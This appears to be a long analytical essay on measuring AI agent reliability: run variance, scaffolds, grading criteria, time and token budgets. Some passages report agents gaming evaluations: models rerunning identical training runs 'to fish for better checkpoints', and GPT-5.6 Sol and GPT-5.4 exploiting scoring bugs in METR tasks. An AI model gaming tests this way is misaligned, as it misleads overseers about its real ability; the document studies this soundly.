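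The study also tried to measure how much variation grows with task length, by dividing the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The four best models had the highest ratios, about 2.4 to 2.6, and the paper treats a high ratio as a mark of capability. The ratio adds little information beyond the success rates, because pass-or-fail results with success rate p have variance p(1 − p). GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7% of shorter tasks and 72.7% of longer ones, which gives a ratio of 2.35, close to the paper's 2.37. A model that succeeded 95% of the time at every length would have a ratio of 1, and would look worse than one whose success rate fell from 95% on shorter tasks to 75% on longer ones.

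Rankings were uncertain even with 99 tasks at each length and three runs of each task. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks with 94.9%, but the top four models were within two points of one another and their margins of error were four to five points. The evidence for its fourth place on the longest tasks is stronger, because it scored 66.7% and the three models above it scored 80% to 83%, with margins of seven to nine points.

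A smaller trial before the main study showed that infrastructure can bias such comparisons. Three models on free accounts hit their daily usage limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers excluded the runs that the limits had cut off and used paid accounts in the main study.

You can't tell from a success rate alone whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones by luck. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent passes or fails each task with a score called outcome consistency. The score is the average of (2r − 1)² over all tasks, where r is the agent's observed success rate across several runs of a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes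 it half the time.

Consistency can't be measured this way with one run, because r is then either 0 or 1 and every task scores 1. If the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, the true score is 0, but the expected score from n runs is 1/n, which is still 0.2 after five runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures, including how steady an agent's costs are, whether it copes with reworded instructions and broken tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. For outcome consistency, part of such a lag could come from how the score is calculated. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% success on every task becomes far more useful, but its consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0.

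### A research agent that beat a published method once

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent research problems from five papers that had won recognition at 2025 conferences. The researchers removed each paper's own method from its code and left the earlier methods for the agent to beat. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in a scaffold the researchers built, had three runs per problem, each with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

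Only one of the 15 runs beat the best earlier method, and it also beat the published one. The task in that run was to explain which parts of a series of measurements over time drive a model's predictions. On the first of two metrics, the run scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the best earlier one. The other two runs on the same problem averaged about 0.20, so the average of all three was 0.329, well below the score of the method the agent started with. Someone who saw only the best run might conclude that the agent does better than published research.

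Even the winning run came out ahead only under a particular way of combining the two metrics. On the second metric, none of the three runs scored above 0.525, while the earlier method scored 0.573 and the published method 0.602. The paper's headline improvement of 11.5% over the earlier method averages a 31% gain on the first metric and an 8% loss on the second.

The other problems also had large gaps between the best run and the average. On one, which involved teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, but its three runs averaged 30.8%. The earlier method reached 86.8%. Across all five problems, the agent averaged 39% of the published methods' scores, or 76% counting only its best run on each problem.

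One success in 15 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for the agent's success rate on a mixture of problems like these. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so this rate is weak evidence about current agents. A more lasting lesson is that three runs of the same agent on the same problem can include both better and worse results than the published one.

### When the model and the scaffold change together

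The ten-pass averages from Bjarnason and colleagues also show how much a ranking of models can depend on the scaffold and settings.

| Model | nano-agent, recommended temperature | nano-agent, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym, recommended temperature | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 16.4% | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 20.4% | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 63.8% | 34.9% | 35.4% |

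At the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE by 32 points on the nano-agent scaffold but by only half a point on the R2E-Gym scaffold, which is too little to distinguish from chance even after ten passes. The gap narrowed mostly because Devstral-2 lost almost half its score on R2E-Gym. DeepSWE gained only three points there, although its developers had trained it with that scaffold. The design of the scaffolds may not be the cause, because nano-agent also allowed up to 500 tool calls and R2E-Gym only 100. On R2E-Gym, changing only the temperature reversed another ranking. DeepSWE beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures and lost to it by 3.1 points at temperature 0.

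Scaffolds still make a large difference with newer models. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a public set of ARC tasks, which are puzzles meant to measure abstract reasoning. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions. A scaffold that kept the reasoning and condensed old material raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

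If two agents differ in both model and scaffold, a difference in their scores can't be attributed to either one alone. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, and GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex, with one result per problem for each. Relative to the published methods, Codex averaged 0.62 and Claude Code 0.24. Most of the gap comes from missing results, since Claude Code produced no valid submission on three of the five problems and the average counts these as zeros. On the two problems where both agents made valid submissions, Claude Code was slightly ahead on one (0.985 against 0.979) and well behind on the other (0.217 against 0.497). The comparison supports the claim that Codex finished more often in these runs, but not a ranking of the two models.

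The 2025 livestreams of models playing Pokémon had the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in Pokémon Red, a nearly identical game. But Gemini's scaffold included a map of the areas it had explored and a helper for planning routes, and Claude's had different tools. The developer of Gemini's scaffold warned viewers not to treat the streams as a direct comparison. Each result also came from a handful of playthroughs at most, so it was hard to rank even the combinations of model and scaffold.

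One remedy is to give every model the same scaffold. Bespoke Labs does this in its 24-hour tests, using a scaffold called Terminus 2 to isolate the effect of the model. The result still applies only to that scaffold. For example, DeepSWE and Devstral-2 performed equally well with the R2E-Gym scaffold, but Devstral-2 did twice as well as DeepSWE with nano-agent.

Running every model in every scaffold is more informative. *Beyond pass@1* ran ten models in both a basic scaffold and a version that let the agent keep notes. The notes did not improve any model's partial-credit score on long tasks. This is good evidence against this particular kind of memory, at least for these models, because the result doesn't depend on which model the evaluator picked.

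### Rankings from a few long runs

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a method for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's failed to improve performance.

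These results describe one method from each model, so they don't show how much a second attempt would differ, and they are weak evidence that Sol is the better researcher. The choice of what to count also matters more than the gap between the models. Sol's method made training slower, and part of its gain came from outside the task's scope. A more generous assessment that ignores this gives it 35%.

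The evidence that both models fell far short is much stronger. Owen and Bye report that both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and were probably trained on the paper, also failed to match the paper's result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. Bad luck in one run is unlikely to explain all of these failures.

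Prime Intellect, which builds infrastructure for AI training, did far more runs for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It did 153 runs across 18 models, some lasting more than eight days. The agents had to change the recipe for training a small language model so that the model reached a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe needed 2,600. For most models the company started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The table gives some of the results, and lower numbers are better.

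| Model | Scaffold | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Codex | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |
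| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

According to Prime Intellect, two runs of the same model in the same scaffold differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point. If 54 steps is a typical difference and the results follow a bell curve, the best results of two identical agents with three runs each would typically differ by about 40 steps. The 24-hour scores therefore do not show that Fable 5 is better. Its final lead of 194 steps is much larger, but its run also lasted three times as long.

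Other neighbouring places in the table are equally uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was 60 steps ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol after a day but 16 behind at the end, when Sol had run for almost twice as long. Kimi K3 finished 44 steps better in Prime Agent than in Kimi Code, a difference that luck could easily produce. Continuing only the best of three runs also favours agents whose results vary a lot, because they are more likely to have one very good run.

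The amount of feedback agents get can also change their ranking. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which an agent has to learn the hidden preferences of a language-model judge from a limited number of scores. They chose small artificial tasks because long runs vary so much that other effects are hard to measure. Fable 5 did better than every other model when scores were scarce, but was only about level with Opus 4.6 when agents were allowed the most scores. An evaluator who tested only one limit could have reported either a clear winner or a tie, depending on the limit.

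Five runs per agent is a common compromise in tests based on games and simulated businesses. Epoch AI has models play Earthborne Rangers, a long and complicated board game, five times each (ten for some older results) and publishes 90% confidence intervals. Each run has several playthroughs, and only the better of the last two counts, so the score reflects what an agent can do after practice. Epoch AI tells the agents this rule in advance.

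Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, also used five runs per model. Each model managed a simulated vending-machine business with the same tools, so the scaffold was not designed to favour any of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but its worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. A single run per model could easily have ranked it below much weaker models. Averaging five runs gives a more reliable ranking, but when results vary this much, the ranking is still uncertain unless the gap between models is large.

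### When a few runs are enough

Defenders of small tests can reply that many important gaps are large enough to show up in a few runs. In the Prime Intellect results, Fable 5 was 224 steps ahead of GPT-5.5 after 24 hours, about four times the usual difference between two runs of the same agent. The company acknowledges the high variance but argues that the results still separate the models into tiers. That is a reasonable reading of the table for complete agents, although the order of neighbouring places is uncertain. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when the company compared the models at equal time, an equal number of experiments or equal output, so their position doesn't depend on one choice of budget.

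Progress over time can produce gaps of this size. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Evaluators can detect a change that large with fewer than a hundred runs per model.

Repetition across different conditions also helps. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on teaching a model new categories, and the agent proposed a variation on the same approach in every one. If an agent tried something different in a fifth of its runs, it would use the same approach 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. A failure that recurs with a second model in a second scaffold, as in the shadow evaluations of July 2026, is also harder to blame on luck or on one faulty setup.

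Transcripts can help explain a result even when the scores are inconclusive. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested a version of their scaffold that let the agent run several experiments at once, with one run per problem. It averaged 0.13, compared with 0.39 for the original, but the original's scores varied so much between runs that the difference is weak evidence. On the problem of teaching a model new categories, the new version scored above the original's average. The transcripts are better evidence that the new feature hurt the agent's work. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. It could not have made that mistake in the same form without the new feature.

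Prime Intellect's explanation for its ranking is that almost all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested borderline results more carefully and retried ideas that had failed earlier once the recipe had changed. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent itself measured the random variation in training instead of relying on the slightly inflated estimate in its instructions, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. This pattern makes it more plausible that the gaps reflect skill, although the company looked for the explanation after it knew which models had done well.

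An explanation of one run may not describe the agent's usual behaviour. In the Django example, an evaluator who saw only the failed run could correctly trace the failure to a search that was too narrow. But the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the agent generally searches too narrowly, because the same agent, with the same settings, searched the whole directory in the other run.

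## Studies that grade the same work by different criteria

Researchers can grade an agent's finished work again by a different success criterion instead of repeating the run. Because the work is the same, any change in the result comes from the criterion. Most studies that do this use many short tasks rather than one long one, but an evaluator with a single long run also has to choose a criterion.

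### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent submits its repair as a patch, a proposed change to the code. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests: one that fails on the original code and should pass after the repair, and one that passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards.

In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often patches that pass the tests would also get past a maintainer. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code.)

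METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from humans. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

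To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these on a single review. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have merged a patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of the passing patches were unmergeable even after the adjustment, but these averages put the share closer to 40%.

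The table compares the unadjusted results. The agents' figures are averages worked out from METR's reported gaps.

| Criterion | Human patches | Agents' patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 100% | 58% |
| At least 80% of the way to being mergeable | 85% | 34% |
| A maintainer would merge it | 68% | 23% |

The middle row shows that maintainers' strictness about finishing touches explains only part of the gap. When METR counted mostly complete patches as successes, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8.

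METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline, so the size of the gap is less certain than its standard error implies. The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human patches, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 54% to 80%. With a baseline of 54% the gap would be about 15 points, and with 80% about 29. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large.

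METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. Failed patches could be valid more often than this check suggests, because the exact 95% confidence interval for one in 27 extends to 19% and METR did not choose the patches at random. When METR corrected for the rate it had found, the results hardly changed.

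The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the results can't separate the effect of the project from that of the maintainer. An evaluation in which one expert judges one finished run has the same problem, usually without any human work graded by the same expert to show how strict they are.

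METR also expressed the results as time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates depend on extrapolation, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR is confident that the tests give much longer horizons, but not that the two measures are improving at different rates. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

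METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The review was also not fully realistic. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made their decisions less reliable, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

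### Strict completion and partial credit

METR had tried a similar comparison on a smaller scale the year before. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

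A patch counted as complete only if its core function worked, it included adequate tests and documentation, its formatting followed the project's rules, and its code had no other serious quality problems. Four of the 15 patches had passed the developers' tests. Of those four, three had a working core function, one had adequate documentation, one had clean formatting, and none included adequate tests.

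None of the 15 patches was mergeable, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0 to 22% for the share that would be. For the four that passed the tests, the interval is 0 to 60%. The study is therefore good evidence that passing tests did not generally make this agent's patches mergeable, but poor evidence of how often they would be mergeable. METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

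All 15 patches score zero under the strict criterion. If each of the five requirements counts equally, the patches that passed the tests average 35% and the others 17%. If a working core function counts for half the total and the other four requirements share the rest equally, the averages are 50% and 10%. Partial credit shows a real difference between the patches that the strict criterion hides, but the size of that difference depends on the weights the evaluator chooses.

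METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable, which is a form of partial credit with a more natural unit. The estimates averaged 26 minutes for the patches that had passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. The developers originally took 1.3 hours per task on average, so a person starting from a passing patch would still have about a third of the work to do. METR calls these estimates rough and subjective, and they exclude the time needed to find out what was wrong.

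A firm that wants to use an agent unattended should care most about strict completion, because a patch that is 90% finished still needs a programmer. Repair time should matter more to a programmer who plans to finish the work anyway. The agent never fully completed a task, but its better patches may have saved almost an hour each.

Even good human work can get very different scores under partial-credit and pass/fail grading. In METR's 2026 study, the human patches were on average about 90% of the way to being mergeable, but maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The difference can be much larger on a project with many parts. If a project has ten parts and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each, independently of the others, its average partial score is 90%, but it completes the whole project only about 35% of the time.

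The two approaches can also rank runs in opposite orders. *FrontierCS 2* reports both kinds of result, and some runs that missed a target scored higher than runs that passed. Reporting only one of the two means choosing whether strong performance in one area can make up for a shortfall in another.

Strict grading can also give zero to a run that solved the problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published accuracy figure. The model diagnosed an obscure fault in the environment, repaired it and computed the right value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the software collected the answer. The run counts as a failure, as would one in which the agent never got the code to start.

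### Graders that reject correct answers or accept no work

That run came from CORE-Bench, whose automatic grading also rejected some correct answers that agents did submit on time. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when the team moved the model from its own scaffold to Claude Code. After Nicholas Carlini pointed out errors in the grading, the team checked the agent's work by hand, marked its answers to eight tasks as correct, and removed one task that needed a dataset no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95% without any new work by the agent.

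Some false fails came from how the benchmark handled small variations in results. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of a further run. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader could reject a correct answer over a tiny rounding difference. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader rejected reasonable interpretations of them.

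These errors were much harder to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 15% of correct work. Grading errors then make up about 4% of the recorded failures for an agent that really solves 20% of the tasks, but about 74% for one that really solves 95%. As with server crashes, evaluators have more reason to check a failure by hand before reporting it when the agent is better.

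The December hand-checking focused on tasks that the agent had failed, so it was likely to raise the score. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so their decisions could only lower the score in that study. The studies' opposite results are therefore not evidence that graders of code are too lenient and graders of research too strict. Reviewers have to check both passes and failures to find both kinds of error.

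Nadgir and colleagues checked the grading of CORE-Bench by searching the transcripts with language models and reading many of them themselves. They looked for attempts marked as failures despite valid answers, and for attempts marked as successes even though the agent hadn't reproduced the paper or had made the wrong calculation. Among the benchmark's 45 tasks, they found 15 task-level errors, including wrong reference answers, badly worded questions and tasks that no one could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts that could let an agent get the answer without reproducing the result. So the original scores could have been too low on some tasks and too high on others.

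The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, producing the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in the team's own scaffold. The gap between the scaffolds was 7.6 points, compared with 36 on the original benchmark. Faulty tasks and grading may have caused part of the original gap, but the comparison can't confirm this because the tasks had changed and the model's settings differed between the two scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues also expect to find more faults, because some appear only in particular runs.

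*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. In some of these tasks, the correct response is to refuse the request and leave the booking database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so a grader that checks only the database will pass it.

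*CORE-Bench is solved* mentions this flaw as an example of the grading errors that people have found and fixed in popular benchmarks. Scores from before the fix still reflect the flaw, so an agent that scored 40% on the old airline tasks might have been barely more useful than one that did nothing.

SWE-bench protects against this error because its first set of tests fails on the original code, so an agent has to change something to pass. An evaluator with a single expensive run can make a similar check with little extra work by grading the starting files before the agent touches them. If those files already pass, or earn a large share of the partial credit, the success criterion needs to change.

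### Runs in which the agent exploits the scoring

False passes are harder to handle when the agent finds and uses a flaw in the test. METR calls it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. An evaluator who detects cheating can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it.

METR (2026) tried all three in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. The table shows the resulting estimates of the model's time horizon at 50% success.

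| Treatment of exploited runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates are well above that. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

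If an evaluation is meant to show that an agent can do the work, counting a run in which it took a shortcut as a success gives it credit for work it did not do. Counting the run as a failure suits a customer who needed the work, but it can underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might also have been able to solve the task properly.

Discarding runs in which an agent exploited the task skews the results if agents exploit some kinds of task more than others. When METR discarded such runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. If there is only one run, discarding it leaves no result, and replacing it with a new run creates a selection problem unless the evaluator discloses the first attempt.

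The choice of rule can also change a ranking. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when exploited runs counted as failures and 13 hours when they counted as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours, which put it well ahead of GPT-5.4 under the first rule and slightly behind under the second. The article is weaker evidence than METR's own report because it is AI-generated and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own.

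All of these rules also depend on finding the exploited runs. METR normally does six runs per task. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them and decide whether to change their scores. Any exploit they miss still counts as a success, so even METR's strict rule does not guarantee a cautious estimate. METR also believes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may partly reflect how the evaluator wrote the instructions.

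Evaluators can reduce the problem by repairing the tasks. When METR (2026) updated its set of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, together almost a third of the set. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit, or contained scoring errors. An evaluator who writes a new task for a single long run should expect similar faults and has fewer runs to find them in.

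### Whether a stricter criterion corrects an error

When the stricter of two judges finds that the work fails by the original standard, the stricter result is correct and the other is inflated. In METR's 2025 study, one of the four patches that passed the tests lacked a working core function. The tests were supposed to detect that, so the pass was a mistake. In the 2026 study, maintainers likewise rejected some passing patches for not fixing the problem or for breaking other parts of the program.

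A maintainer's dislike of how a working patch is written doesn't show an error in the tests, which were never meant to measure style. The maintainer is answering a different question, whether the project should take responsibility for the code. Critics changed the question in a similar way when they compared the C compiler with the work of professional engineers, and experts can do the same when they grade an agent's research paper by the standards of a good journal.

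METR found both kinds of rejection, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With the next model, Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had code quality as their only fault, so the acceptance rate barely rose. Most of this progress therefore doesn't show up in the acceptance rate, and the test pass rate overstates how much of the new work was usable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

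Faulty tasks probably can't explain most of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible, well below METR's adjusted gap of 24 points. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that flawed tests and contamination (models having seen the tasks or answers in training) now limit the benchmark's value for measuring the best models. Contamination would raise scores by helping agents write patches that pass the tests, but it wouldn't by itself explain why maintainers reject those patches.

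A stricter criterion is fair to an agent only if the agent could have known about it. The projects in METR's 2025 study document their standards publicly, so an agent could have looked them up, and METR considered the tasks solvable without private information. The projects are also large and mature, with unusually high standards for documentation and testing. A small firm that needs a script for internal use might accept code that these projects would send back.

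Human programmers often don't meet the standard on their first attempt either. The 2026 study compared the agents' first drafts with human patches that the projects had already merged, in most cases probably after a reviewer had asked for changes. METR did not measure how many human first drafts its maintainers would accept, but the share is probably below the 68% for merged patches. If it were 50%, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would rise from about 33% to 46%.

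A fairer comparison would have maintainers grade first drafts from both humans and agents, or let both revise their work in response to reviews until it was acceptable. METR suggests a version of the second approach, measuring how long agents and humans take to produce a finished patch. An agent that needs three rounds of corrections but finishes in an hour would do well on this test but fail one that graded only its first submission.

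## Time limits, budgets and human help

A grader can judge only the work that exists when a run stops, and often the agent doesn't choose when to stop. Time or budget runs out, a server crashes, or a website blocks the agent with a check for human visitors. In other runs, the agent chooses to stop with most of its time unused. The evaluator can let the run end there, extend it or help the agent, and extending or helping can turn a failure into a success.

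### Failed, or not finished yet

Suppose two agents each attempt a task ten times, with a 12-hour limit on each run. Agent A submits a correct answer in five runs, after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 hours, and a wrong answer in the other five, always within four hours. Agent B submits a correct answer in seven runs, after 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 hours, and is still working in the other three when time runs out. The table shows what an evaluator would have seen at each time limit.

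| Time limit | A's successes | B's successes | B's unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 |
| 12 hours | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 |

With a four-hour limit, A has five failures and B has nine. A's five failures were wrong answers, so more time would not have changed them. The evaluator stopped B's nine runs before they had succeeded. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, because all we know about the time to success is that it exceeds four hours. A's final success rate in these runs is 50%, while B's could be anything from 10% to 100%. A firm that needs an answer within four hours should still choose A, but the four-hour test doesn't show that B can't do the task.

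Success rates are harder to estimate when runs stop at different times. Suppose a server outage at hour four ends three of B's nine unfinished runs, and two of the other six succeed by hour eight. Counting the three lost runs as failures gives B a success rate of 30% at eight hours, and discarding them gives 43%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, includes each lost run up to the time it stopped. Nine of the ten runs had not succeeded by hour four, and four of the six that continued had still not succeeded by hour eight. The estimate is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 4/6 = 40%, the same as in the table. The method assumes that runs that are going badly are no more likely than others to be cut short, which is doubtful when the agent itself gives up.

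### RE-Bench and the crossover between agents and experts

In 2024, METR found a reversal of this kind between agents and people. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues set seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Agents and people started from the same solution, with the same hardware and a way to score their progress. The agents used o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two scaffolds.

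With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. An evaluator who tested only one of these limits could have reported that agents were far better than experts, about equal to them or far worse.

The human score at 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not one person's work over 32 hours. The agents' scores also came from their best attempts. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but agents produced new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts, and a few were very good. On one problem, speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip, both models beat all nine experts who tried it.

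Newer models do far better on the same problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which compiles pass-or-fail results from METR's records, lists pass rates of 1% for o1-preview, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use a pass mark instead of the 2024 scale and include no human results, so they don't show whether experts would still overtake the agents with more time. But experts could beat Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3 percentage points on this measure.

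### How scores change with the token budget

Many evaluators limit tokens instead of hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much such limits matter. They gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct. HealthBench gives partial credit, so there they counted the best submission.

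| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
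| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are also the least certain. They varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

A small gain in the table can mean that the usual budget was already generous. The Decoder, an AI news site, described related work by AISI in July 2026, in which raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. These same benchmarks gained almost nothing from a further increase. On HealthBench, however, all the models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget did not help them in that setup.

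AISI's long cyber tests show that a larger token budget can improve an agent's progress without changing its pass-or-fail result. One simulated exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, but the best single run still completed only 22 steps. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps across all ten.

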